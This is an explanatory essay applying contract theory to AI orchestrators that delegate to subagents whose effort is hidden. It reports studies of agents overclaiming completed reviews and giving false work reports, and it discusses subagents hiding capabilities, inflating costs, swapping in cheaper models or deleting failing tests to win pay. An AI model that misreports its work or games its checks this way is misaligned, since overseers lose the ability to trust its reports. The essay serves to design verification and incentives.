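# Incentives and verification for AI subagents whose effort cannot be observed

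## Delegating to subagents whose effort cannot be seen

Many AI systems now handle a large task by having one system, the orchestrator, assign parts of it to other AI systems, its subagents, and combine what they return. The orchestrator normally sees the finished part and a short message about it, but not how many sources a subagent read, how many tests it ran or, in some arrangements, which model did the work. Economists have long studied the same situation among people as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent, who must put in the effort to do it carefully, while the principal gets most of the benefit. If the principal cannot observe how carefully the agent works, the agent has a reason to work less carefully. Economists call this moral hazard, and in contract theory they look for payment rules that give the agent a reason to work carefully.

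### A searcher, a coder and a tester

Suppose a company's billing service starts failing because an outside software library changed. An orchestrator assigned to repair it sets up a pipeline of subagents that use one another's outputs. A searcher reads the library's documentation and reports what changed, a coder rewrites the affected files, and a tester runs the test suite and reports whether the repair works.

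Each subagent can work carefully or put in less effort. The searcher can open two pages out of twenty, the coder can skip trying its fix on the case that failed, and the tester can run only the quick tests. Effort here means anything that uses more of the subagent's resources and makes a good result more likely, such as more tokens (the chunks of text that language models process and sellers usually bill for), a stronger model, or extra searches or tests. Shirking means choosing the less careful action, which uses fewer resources, when the orchestrator cannot see the choice.

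How much the orchestrator can see depends on who runs the subagents. Suppose first that one company runs both the orchestrator and the subagents. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's guide to its toolkit for building agents, a subagent works in a separate conversation and returns only its final message to the parent, so its searches and test runs stay in that conversation. Anthropic lists this as a benefit, since a subagent can search dozens of files without filling up the orchestrator's context, the limited text a model can work from at once. The developer can still fix a subagent's model, reasoning effort, tools and maximum number of turns. In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator itself chooses the instruction, context, tools and model for each subtask. It typically gets back a summary of the result, any files, and error logs if something broke. Such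 an orchestrator has a record of which model did the work, but not of what the model did in each turn.

Another firm's agent is harder to observe. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol first published by Google in 2025, lets one agent delegate work to another. The buyer's side receives a card listing the agent's skills, a task ID, the states the task passes through, and the output (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The seller's model, tools, memory and plan stay private.

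| | The company's own subagent | Another firm's agent over A2A |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Model | Chosen by the developer or orchestrator | Hidden |
| Tokens and turns | Effort level and turn limit set in advance; actual use not in the final message | Hidden, apart from what the seller reports |
| Searches, file reads, tests | Hidden unless someone reads the log | Hidden |
| Claim of completion | In the final message | A task state of "completed" |
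| Output | Final message and files | Files, text or data |

A supervisor can usually observe a subagent's effort, but doing so takes work. Anthropic's toolkit tags the messages that come from inside a subagent, so a developer's program can pick them out. But *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) points out that this kind of monitoring helps only if the supervisor can verify intermediate work with little effort, and delegation tends to make that hard. For example, an orchestrator that reads everything its searcher read saves little work by delegating the search.

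The delegating agent receives the subagent's own account of its work, but that account is a poor substitute for observing the work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on a set of file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service, and checked the log of every run to see which files the agent had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Of these incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review, and another 27.5% ended without mentioning the gap.

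Adding subagents did not fix this. In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade delegation for six of the models. Requiring it raised the share of complete reviews, but the models still claimed that 50.3% of the remaining incomplete reviews were complete. The team designed its scenarios to be demanding, so these rates may not apply to easy jobs.

Coding agents can also misreport their work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one case, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls meant to create them and announced that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new routine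 discarded every database command it received because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but running the code once would have exposed the fault.

For the tester, the closest case comes from *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents. One builder, GPT-5.6 Sol, reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Nine of the builders' reports contradicted the record of the work, and all nine included a claim of completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The sample is small, but it suggests that an orchestrator can mostly trust a subagent's report of partial completion or failure and needs to check claims of completion.

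### Effort, ability and honest error

If the repair to the billing service fails, the coder may have skipped the check that would have caught the fault (hidden effort). It may instead have run on a model too weak for the job, so that trying harder would not have helped (hidden ability). Or it may have worked carefully on a good model and still been wrong.

Rauba and colleagues call the first two moral hazard and adverse selection, terms from economics. Moral hazard concerns actions the agent takes after delegation that the principal cannot observe. Adverse selection concerns facts about itself that the agent knows before delegation and can misrepresent to get better terms. The A2A card is an obvious place for adverse selection, because the seller writes the list of skills that an orchestrator reads when it decides where to send work. Ghumare remarks that the list's examples are closer to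 product copy than to documentation.

A bonus for good results can get a subagent to try harder, but it cannot supply ability the subagent lacks, so the orchestrator needs to check ability through trials or a track record before delegating. Payment cannot fix honest errors either, though a second check may catch them.

An investigator with a log can partly tell skipped reading from error or limited ability. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files and made sure that all the files in a scenario fitted within each model's context, so lack of room could not explain an unopened file. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the lines needed to spot them, and 1.8% when they had not. The agents evidently had most of the ability they needed but did not always do the reading. The remaining 16.8%, which agents read past without reporting, look more like error or limited ability.

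Without a log, this distinction is hard to draw. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that the opacity of delegated work hides the difference between incompetence and malice. Moral hazard doesn't require malice, though, and researchers disagree about how much malice to expect. Rauba and colleagues base part of their case on experiments in which models pursued covert goals. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but they expect this to change once agents act for many different owners. This disagreement matters little for the theory that follows, which assumes only that a subagent's behavior tends toward whatever leaves it best off after costs. Payment rules would not influence a subagent that lacked this tendency.

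### The basic model

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model. The subagent chooses from a list of possible actions. Action *i* costs it c(i), and at least one action costs nothing, which represents turning the job down or doing almost nothing. Action *i* produces outcome *j* with probability q(i, j), and outcome *j* is worth r(j) to the orchestrator. The orchestrator sees the outcome but not the action.

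It therefore has to attach payments to outcomes. A contract is a list of payments t(j), one per outcome, that the orchestrator fixes in advance. Payments cannot be negative, a condition called limited liability: the subagent may earn nothing, but it never owes anything. Both sides care only about averages. If T(i) is the average payment after action *i*, and R(i) the average value of what it produces, then

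- the subagent gets T(i) − c(i),
- the orchestrator gets R(i) − T(i),
- and together they get R(i) − c(i), whatever the payments are.

The subagent's best response to a contract is the action with the highest T(i) − c(i). By convention, it breaks ties in the orchestrator's favor. The orchestrator anticipates this response and picks the contract that leaves it the most after paying the subagent. Two quantities measure how well this turns out. The first best is the highest total value, R(i) − c(i), of any action, which the orchestrator could reach if it could see effort and order it. The rent is what the subagent receives beyond the cost of its effort because that effort is hidden.

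Now suppose the coder is the only subagent. Careful work lowers its payoff by 0.1 and produces a successful repair with probability 0.9. Careless work doesn't lower its payoff and succeeds with probability 0.5. A success is worth 1 to the orchestrator and a failure 0. The expected total payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with careful work and 0.5 with careless work, so the first best is careful work, with a total of 0.8.

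A flat fee will not produce it. The coder collects the fee either way and saves 0.1 by shirking. Suppose instead that the orchestrator pays a bonus *b* on success and nothing on failure. The coder works carefully if

0.9b − 0.1 ≥ 0.5b, that is, b ≥ 0.1 / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25.

The denominator is the coder's marginal contribution, the amount by which its effort raises the chance of success. A smaller contribution requires a larger bonus. With a bonus of 0.25, the expected payment is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so the coder keeps a rent of 0.125 after its cost of 0.1. The orchestrator keeps 0.9 − 0.225 = 0.675, which is less than the 0.8 it would keep if it could observe the coder's effort and pay exactly 0.1, but more than the 0.5 it gets by paying nothing and accepting careless work.

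The coder earns a rent because it could be careless, still succeed half the time and collect 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average, so careful work must leave it at least as well off. Fines would remove the rent. If the coder received 0.125 on success and paid 0.125 on failure, careful work would earn it exactly its cost of 0.1 on average and careless work would earn zero. The coder would again be just willing to work, and the orchestrator would keep the full 0.8. Limited liability rules out such fines.

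In this example the rent only moves value from the orchestrator to the subagent, because the orchestrator still chooses to buy effort. On a smaller project, where success was worth 0.4 instead of 1, effort would add 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 to the expected value at a cost of 0.1, so it would still be worthwhile. But the orchestrator would have to pay 0.225 to get it, so it would accept careless work instead. This happens whenever success is worth between 0.25 and about 0.56, and the net value that effort would have added is then lost.

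If the coder's model is so weak that it succeeds half the time however hard it tries, no bonus will induce effort, and an orchestrator that offers 0.25 anyway pays 0.125 on average for nothing. Even with a capable model, a careful coder fails one time in ten and gets no bonus when it does, because the orchestrator cannot tell which failures happened despite care. If the orchestrator thought careful and careless work equally likely beforehand, a failure would raise the probability of carelessness to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%, and a success would lower it only to about 36%.

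All of this depends on the orchestrator observing the outcome directly. If it pays the bonus whenever the coder says the repair works, and saying so takes no effort, the coder can collect 0.25 whether or not it puts effort into the repair, and the contract is a flat fee again. Given what Smyth, Yang and their colleagues found about such statements, this is the more realistic worry for most pipelines, so checking outputs matters as much as the size of the payment.

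### What can serve as payment

If the coder belongs to another firm, payment is money and the hidden-effort model applies almost literally, because the firm pays for the tokens it uses and keeps whatever it does not spend. The usual way of charging fits badly. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, observe that an agent billed by the token gains from padding its work, overthinking simple problems and secretly running a cheaper model. Dütting and colleagues contrast per-token and subscription pricing with contracts that pay for results. Limited liability is also a fair assumption when a buyer can do little more than withhold payment. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent that defaults might have to cover the extra cost of finding a replacement, which is the kind of fine that shrinks rent. Results about the cheapest contract, paying a fixed share of the value,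 hidden choices of model, dividing pay within a team and the difficulty of computing the best division all apply most directly to this case.

The company's own coder is different, because the company pays for all the tokens and the coder keeps none of the savings. In Ruan and colleagues' objective, which is success minus a weighted cost, the cost falls on the system as a whole. The theory applies only if somebody gives the subagent a payoff of its own.

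One way to give a subagent incentives is to state them in the prompt, such as points for a successful repair and a deduction for each extra test. Points are unlimited, so the orchestrator loses nothing by giving a subagent rent, and it can also include penalties. It can offer a bonus of 2.5 points as easily as one of 0.25, so there is little reason to look for the contract with the smallest expected reward. The contract must still make careful work more rewarding than careless work, including when several subagents' efforts depend on one another. Whether a model acts on the stated payoffs must be tested. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) found that some models followed them closely and others did not.

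The other way is to use reward during training, where a grader scores a model's attempts and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more common. The subagent receives this reward before it joins a pipeline, and the grading rule serves as the contract. Reward, like points, requires no money, so the difficulty again lies in what the grader can see. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that models may have learned to overclaim from graders who could not tell finished work from a convincing report of it. Results on inspection, on checking each stage and on outputs that come with proofs are most relevant here because they give the grader something better than a claim to score. A buyer who pays another firm's agent in money can use them for the same purpose.

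## Paying one subagent by results

A single inequality was enough to find the coder's bonus of 0.25 because the coder had only two ways to work and the repair could only succeed or fail. Most jobs have more ways to work and more possible outcomes. Economists have a general method for finding the best contract for these jobs.

### One linear program per action

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart published the method in 1983. The orchestrator takes each action in turn and looks for the cheapest contract under which the subagent would choose it. For action *i*, it looks for payments t(j), none of them negative, that

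- make the expected payment T(i) as small as possible,
- while keeping T(i) − c(i) ≥ T(k) − c(k) for every other action *k*.

Each T is a sum of payments weighted by fixed probabilities, so the goal and the constraints are all linear, and standard software can solve the resulting linear programs quickly. The orchestrator solves one program per action, subtracts each expected payment from the value R(i) that the action produces, and picks the action that leaves it the most. For careful work on the billing repair, the program requires the payment for success to exceed the payment for failure by at least 0.25, so the orchestrator pays the least by offering 0.25 for success and nothing for failure.

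Dütting and colleagues work through an example with three actions and three outcomes. The example fits a coder that can do nothing, patch quickly or repair carefully, on a job with higher stakes than the billing repair.

| | No fix (worth 0) | Partial fix (worth 1) | Full repair (worth 7) | Cost | Average value |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick patch | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
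| Careful repair | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 |

The first best is careful work, worth 6 − 2 = 4 in total. Careful work costs the coder 1 more than a quick patch and raises the chance of a full repair by 1/3, so the payment for a full repair must exceed the payment for a partial fix by at least 3. The cheapest contract pays 3 for a full repair and nothing otherwise. The expected payment is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, which covers the coder's cost of 2 and leaves it a rent of 0.5. The orchestrator keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. To get a quick patch instead, the orchestrator only has to cover the coder's cost of 1, and it keeps 4 − 1 = 3. The best contract therefore induces careful work, and the orchestrator keeps less than the first-best value of 4 only because of the coder's rent.

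If the orchestrator also paid 1 for a partial fix, the coder would earn 1 from a quick patch and only 2/3 from careful work. It would switch to the quick patch, and the orchestrator would keep 2.

### Which actions a contract can induce

The linear program has no solution for some actions, however much the orchestrator is willing to pay. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that an orchestrator can induce an action exactly when no random mixture of the other actions gives every outcome the same probability as that action does, at a lower average cost to the subagent.

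Suppose the coder on the billing repair could also work at medium effort and succeed with probability 0.7. If the coder instead tossed a coin to choose between careful and careless work, it would also succeed with probability 0.7, at an average cost of 0.05. If medium effort costs 0.04, any bonus between 0.2 and 0.3 leads the coder to choose it. If medium effort costs 0.06, no bonus does, because any bonus large enough to make it better than careless work for the coder makes careful work better still.

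If a cheaper mixture exists, no contract can induce the action. Under any contract, the mixture earns the same expected payment as the action and costs less, so at least one of the actions in it leaves the subagent better off. *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proves the converse using the dual, a companion that every linear program has. When no contract induces the action, the dual has solutions of unlimited size, and scaling one of them so that its entries add up to 1 gives the weights of a cheaper mixture.

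The condition is most restrictive for work that does not affect what the orchestrator observes. If reading ten more pages of documentation does not change the probability of anything the orchestrator will see, the subagent can skip them and get the same outcomes with less effort, so no payment based on those observations will induce the extra reading.

### Paying for evidence of effort

When the orchestrator wants careful work and the only real alternative is careless work, the cheapest contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under careful work divided by its probability under careless work. For the billing repair, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for success and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for failure.

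Suppose a contract also pays for some other outcome. The orchestrator could drop that payment and raise the one for the highest-ratio outcome until a careful coder expects the same total as before. A careless coder would expect the same or less than before, because its chance of reaching the highest-ratio outcome is the smallest relative to a careful coder's. The orchestrator may then be able to cut the payment.

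Two outcomes can be worth the same to the orchestrator but differ as evidence of the coder's effort. Suppose the orchestrator can also see, at no cost, whether a successful repair comes with a new test for the case that had failed. A careful coder delivers a success with the test 60% of the time and without it 30% of the time, while a careless coder does so 10% and 40% of the time. The repair is worth 1 either way, but the likelihood ratio of careful to careless work is 6 with the test and 0.75 without it. The orchestrator should therefore pay only for repairs that include the test, and a bonus of 0.1 / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.2 is enough. This lowers the expected payment from 0.225 to 0.12 and the coder's rent from 0.125 to 0.02.

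Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979) derived the general principle for a slightly different agent, one that dislikes risk and would ideally get steady pay. It showed that bonuses and penalties should depart from steady pay in proportion to how strongly the outcome indicates that the agent did or did not make the intended effort, adjusted for its dislike of risk. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström called it surprising that the principal should behave like a statistician inferring effort, since in the model it already knows which action its contract will induce. The evidence still matters because the agent compares what it would earn under each action.

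By the same reasoning, an extra signal is worth using whenever it carries information about the action that the other signals do not. Holmström gives the example of burglary insurance. If precautions make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed deductible after any break-in, and the insurer should cover the rest.

*The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes that the 1979 derivation compares only neighboring levels of effort. But a subagent can switch from a long, careful run to a single quick pass. The linear programs do not have this limitation because they compare the intended action with every alternative.

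### Why the best contract is awkward to use

With more actions, the best contract's payments can be hard to make sense of. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with four actions and six outcomes, worth 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The best contract pays roughly 0.15 for the outcome worth 4.9, 3.93 for the one worth 5, 2.04 for the one worth 5.1, and nothing for the others, including the best outcome. Only a costly action that the principal does not want to induce produces the outcome worth 5.2, so paying for that outcome would only make the action more tempting. But if a coder under this contract produced a result worth 5.1, it could gain 1.89 by making the result slightly worse, so that it was worth 5.

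The contract also leaves the agent indifferent among all four actions, which each earn it about 0.04. If the intended action cost 2.05 instead of the assumed 2, the agent would choose another action, possibly the free one. Any cheapest contract for a costly action has this weakness because it pays only just enough to induce that action. For example, the coder with a bonus of 0.25 would shirk if careful work cost it 0.101.

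A contract can fail badly if the orchestrator leaves a possible action out of its calculation. Suppose the coder discovers that it can work carelessly and then add a test at a cost of 0.01, so that every successful repair includes one. Under the bonus of 0.2 for tested repairs, it earns 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.09 this way, compared with 0.02 from careful work. The orchestrator keeps 0.4, which is less than if it paid nothing. Under the plain bonus of 0.25 for any success, the coder gains nothing by adding the test, so the contract still works.

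### A fixed share of the value

A linear contract pays the subagent a fixed share α of whatever value it produces. The plain bonus for the billing repair is linear, with a share of 25%. Some linear contract is always optimal when only two outcomes are possible and the worse one is worth nothing, but in other cases the best contract may not be linear. Under a share α the subagent's payoff from action *i* is αR(i) − c(i), so as the share rises the subagent moves to actions with higher cost and higher average value. To find the best share, the orchestrator only has to check the shares at which the subagent switches actions. In the three-action example these are 25%, where the coder starts to patch quickly, and 50%, where it starts to work carefully.

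| Payment for partial fix | Payment for full repair | Coder's choice | Coder's payoff | Orchestrator's payoff |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 3 | Careful repair | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.25 (25% share) | 1.75 (25% share) | Quick patch | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 (50% share) | 3.5 (50% share) | Careful repair | 1 | 3 |

The 50% share gives the subagent 0.5 more than the best contract does for either kind of fix. The extra 0.5 doesn't make careful work more attractive than a quick patch, and the orchestrator loses exactly that amount.

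Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen worked out how large such losses can get. With *n* actions, the best linear contract always leaves the principal at least 1/*n* of what the best contract would. To prove this, they gradually raise the agent's share. Whenever the agent switches actions, it is indifferent between the old and new ones, so the principal gets the whole increase in total value. The principal's payoff at that share must therefore be at least as large as the increase. The first best is the sum of at most *n* such increases, so the best of these payoffs is at least 1/*n* of it.

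The loss can be that big. Suppose three actions produce 1, 10 and 100 for certain and cost 0, 8.1 and 97.2. The best linear contract leaves the principal 1, whichever action it induces. A principal that pays 97.2 for the result worth 100 and nothing otherwise keeps 2.8, because here the result reveals the action. Widening the gaps between the values brings the ratio of the two payoffs arbitrarily close to 3.

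Examples like this require costs nearly as large as the value and values that differ enormously. The same paper therefore also gives bounds on the loss that hold for any number of actions. Each doubling of the spread between the lowest and highest average value adds at most 2 to the factor, and each doubling of the spread in costs adds at most 4. A linear contract can do very badly only when there are many actions and both values and costs are widely spread. In the three-action example the factor is only 3.5 / 3, or about 1.17.

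Two later papers describe when linear contracts do better than the worst case. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) finds that if the agent will accept an action slightly worse for it than its best one, a linear contract can secure a constant fraction of the first best, regardless of the number of actions. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) finds that when the principal is unsure of the agent's cost, a linear contract does well unless most of the value comes from the few agents with the lowest costs.

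Another argument for linear contracts applies when the orchestrator doesn't know every action the subagent could take. In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll modeled a principal that knows the costs and outcome probabilities of some of the agent's actions and nothing about any others. The principal judges each contract by the lowest average payoff it could get, whatever the other actions turn out to be. Carroll proved that if both sides care only about averages and payments cannot be negative, no contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one.

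The billing repair shows why. Under a 25% share, the coder can count on 0.125 from the actions the orchestrator knows about. It will switch to an unknown action only if that earns it at least as much, so the action must produce at least 0.5 on average, which leaves the orchestrator at least 0.375 on average. Under the bonus of 0.2 for tested repairs, the coder can count on only 0.02. It would switch to a free action that succeeded just over 10% of the time, always with a test, and the orchestrator would keep about 0.08 on average.

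This way of judging contracts is very pessimistic. An orchestrator that pays the coder nothing is sure of 0.5, because the coder will do careless work without pay, so by Carroll's standard it should not buy effort on the billing repair. Buying effort would make sense only if a success were worth more than about 1.7. The theorem also assumes that the orchestrator sees the true value of the work. The unknown actions can be new ways of working, but not new ways of making a bad repair look good. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a coder that deletes the failing test and gets paid for a "success", which may be the more pressing danger with AI subagents.

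Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen proved that a linear contract also gives the best guarantee when the principal knows every action's cost and average value but not how the value is spread over outcomes. An orchestrator that has kept records of how well a type of subagent does on average is closer to this case.

### Learning the right payment by trial

Suppose the orchestrator knows none of these numbers and can learn only by hiring. In the usual model, it posts a contract in each of S rounds, a subagent responds with the action that is best for it, and the orchestrator sees the outcome. Regret is the orchestrator's total shortfall in payoff compared with using the single best contract in every round.

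For linear contracts, Dütting and colleagues report a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues that the lowest achievable regret over S tasks grows as S^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per task shrinks as S^(−1/3). If the constants are close to 1, that shortfall is about 0.1 after a thousand tasks and 0.01 after a million. Learning is feasible because slightly overpaying the coder does little harm. On the billing repair, raising the coder's share from the ideal 25% to 27% lowers the orchestrator's payoff by only 0.018. At 23%, the coder stops making the effort, and the orchestrator's payoff falls from 0.675 to 0.385. The orchestrator can therefore try evenly spaced shares, and one of them is sure to be just above the best.

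General contracts have no such ladder, because changing several payments at once can tip the subagent into a different action in many ways, and this makes them harder to learn. *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) shows that with *m* possible outcomes, the best achievable regret grows as S^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. That is S^(2/3) for two outcomes, but S^(10/11), nearly linear, for ten. To bring the average shortfall down to 0.1, an orchestrator would need about a thousand tasks with two outcomes, ten thousand with three, and ten times more for each additional outcome. The rate is somewhat better than a limit Zhu and colleagues had stated, and Ai and colleagues argue that the earlier proof does not establish that limit once *m* counts every outcome.

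Their method relies on the fact that raising the payment for one outcome, with the others unchanged, cannot make that outcome less likely. Only the differences between payments matter for incentives, so the orchestrator has *m* − 1 quantities to learn, and each one adds to the number of tasks it needs. Separating repairs with a test from repairs without one cut the coder's rent by 0.105 earlier, but an orchestrator that does not know the probabilities must use more tasks to find the right payments for these finer categories. Their result is a worst case, and they point to faster methods for situations with more structure, such as a small number of actions.

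The orchestrator's regret grows more slowly if it knows it is always dealing with the same subagent. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026) studies agents that choose between two actions and differ only in their cost per unit of effort. If a new agent with a different cost may turn up each time, regret still grows as S^(2/3). If it is always the same agent with one unknown cost, regret grows only as √S. The orchestrator repeatedly narrows the range the cost could lie in, then settles on a contract with a small safety margin. A buyer that keeps sending work to one seller's unchanged coder is in roughly this position.

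### Subagents that conceal what they can do

Most of these learning methods assume that a subagent responds to each contract as if it were the last. A subagent that expects repeat business can do better by consistently acting as if it had worse options. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) models this behavior. The agent chooses which actions to reveal, the principal treats these as the full list and designs the best contract for them, and the agent then has to produce outcomes that match what it revealed.

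If the principal cannot check costs, the agent can keep all the value the work creates. The coder could hide its careless option and behave as if it can only do nothing or work carefully at a cost of 0.9. An orchestrator that believes this can do no better than pay 1 for each success, because careful work succeeds 90% of the time and the average payment must cover the claimed cost. The coder then collects 0.9 on average, spends 0.1 and keeps 0.8, the entire first-best value.

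If the principal can check costs, the agent has to actually incur any cost it reveals, but it can still waste resources to look expensive. Suppose the coder burns extra tokens so that careful work costs it 0.178 instead of 0.1. The bonus needed rises from 0.25 to about 0.44. Even after the waste, the coder's payoff rises from 0.125 to 0.222, while the orchestrator's falls from 0.675 to 0.5, which is what it would get by buying no effort. Deng and Li prove that an agent can always secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, of the first-best value, so the coder can get at least 0.294 by revealing a more elaborate set of actions. The principal's share can be arbitrarily small in bad cases, though not when the agent's productive actions have similar average values.

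Deng and Li assume a principal that never suspects it is being misled, which is a strong assumption for a buyer that can compare several sellers. Carroll's principal expects hidden actions, and a linear contract protects it against them. But it must know the true costs and results of the actions it counts on, and a seller that inflates its costs misreports this information.

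## Hidden choice of model and token budget

The coder in Deng and Li's model wastes tokens to look expensive and so earn a larger bonus. A seller that bills by the token, as most sellers of access to language models do, has a simpler reason to waste them, because it is paid for each one. An agent that runs on such a service chooses which model does the work and how many tokens it uses, and the orchestrator cannot see either choice.

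### What token prices and flat prices reward

Suppose careful work on the billing repair means running a strong model, which costs the coder 0.1 in tokens, and careless work means running a weak model, which costs almost nothing. If the coder bills its token costs plus 25%, careful work earns it a profit of 0.025 and careless work almost none, so it has a reason to work carefully. But going over the same files twice would cost 0.2 and earn it a profit of 0.05, even if the second pass didn't raise the chance of success.

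A flat price has the opposite fault, because the coder keeps whatever it saves by running the weak model. A fixed rate per token has the same fault, because the seller can charge the rate for the advertised model and quietly run a cheaper one. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare provider that pays for summaries of medical notes from the most advanced model. The seller can send some of the notes to a cheaper model, and the provider will probably attribute the weaker summaries to the randomness of language models.

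*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can overstate the number of tokens even in a visible answer, because the same word can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider can report four, and the buyer sees the same word. The paper proves that if the total price is the sum of a price for each token, the provider has no incentive to misreport only when the price is proportional to the number of characters. A buyer can count characters, but a provider paid by the character still gains from giving a longer answer or using a cheaper model.

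The seller usually sets the price in these services, whereas in contract theory the principal normally designs the payment. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) observe that early arrangements often become the norm in an industry even when better ones exist, and say this has arguably happened with AI pricing.

### Auditing which model answered

A buyer could keep the usual prices and try to detect substitution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and tested 24 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to chosen prompts with those of known models. On a medical benchmark, what the resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% right, compared with 83.82% through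 Google's own service. A fingerprint is evidence but not proof of which model answered, and an endpoint that passes one day may serve a different model the next. These resellers also breach the official providers' terms, so their failure rate is weak evidence about sellers with a reputation to protect.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect when a provider has swapped the advertised model for another, and found that methods using only the returned text were weak. Classifiers trained to tell a model from its quantized version, a copy stored at lower numerical precision to save money, were right about half the time, no better than guessing. A statistical test comparing two sets of outputs also did no better than chance when the provider swapped the model on 20% of requests. Log probabilities, the scores a model gives to each token it could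 write, worked better, but many providers do not return them, and the buyer needs a reference copy of the advertised model for comparison. The strongest option was trusted hardware, a sealed part of the processor that can certify which model it is running. It cut throughput by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

Newer audits extract more information from the output text. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask an endpoint for random numbers and strings, because each model produces these with its own biases. When a cheaper model served 30% of requests, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms 1.7% of the time. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed enough for the test to work.

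*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that works with ordinary prompts. The auditor runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely each returned answer would be if that model had written it. It then adjusts for settings that honest providers also vary and counts the answers that still look out of place. When another model answered 10% of 200 requests, the audit detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. It flagged each of the 26 ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. However, when answers were long, it almost never detected that one advertised model had been replaced by its previous version, served from the developer's own platform. It also cannot test proprietary models, because the auditor needs the model's weights.

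Neither audit looks for a cut in the token budget. Zhang, Zhang and Qin deliberately leave out reasoning effort, because a seller that bills by the token gains nothing by reducing it. A seller paid a flat price or by results does gain, and a coding agent that halved its token budget would pass both audits. The audits also test only whether a seller is running the model it names. Another firm's agent that an orchestrator reaches over A2A keeps its model private, so it makes no claim to test. The audits are therefore more useful to the firm that runs the agent and buys model access from another company.

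### Auditing tokens that the buyer never sees

Tokens are even harder to count when the buyer cannot read them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation from OpenAI and Google showing that both companies charge for the reasoning a model does before it answers, which OpenAI does not show to the buyer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token across four OpenAI models of the time. They also trained small neural networks to predict the length of another model's reasoning, but fewer than half of the predictions were within 25% of the actual length, so a buyer cannot easily tell how many tokens to expect.

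The same group's *CoIn* (2025) lets an outside auditor check the provider's count of hidden tokens. The provider makes a numerical fingerprint of each hidden token and commits to the full set with a cryptographic hash, so it cannot change the set later. The auditor then examines a sample and uses a small neural network to judge whether the sampled tokens are related to the answer. In tests, this caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that audits like this can fail because the provider supplies the evidence, and argues that honest billing needs evidence the provider does not control.

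Even with a correct token count, the orchestrator would not know whether the tokens were worth buying. If it pays for results instead, it doesn't need to know the count or the model.

### Paying for the better model's results

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen designed an early scheme of this kind for language models. The buyer wants the seller to use its best model. An automatic evaluator, such as a set of code tests or another language model, scores each answer, and the payment depends on the score. The buyer does not know what each model costs the seller to run, so the contract has to work for any cost difference up to a known limit.

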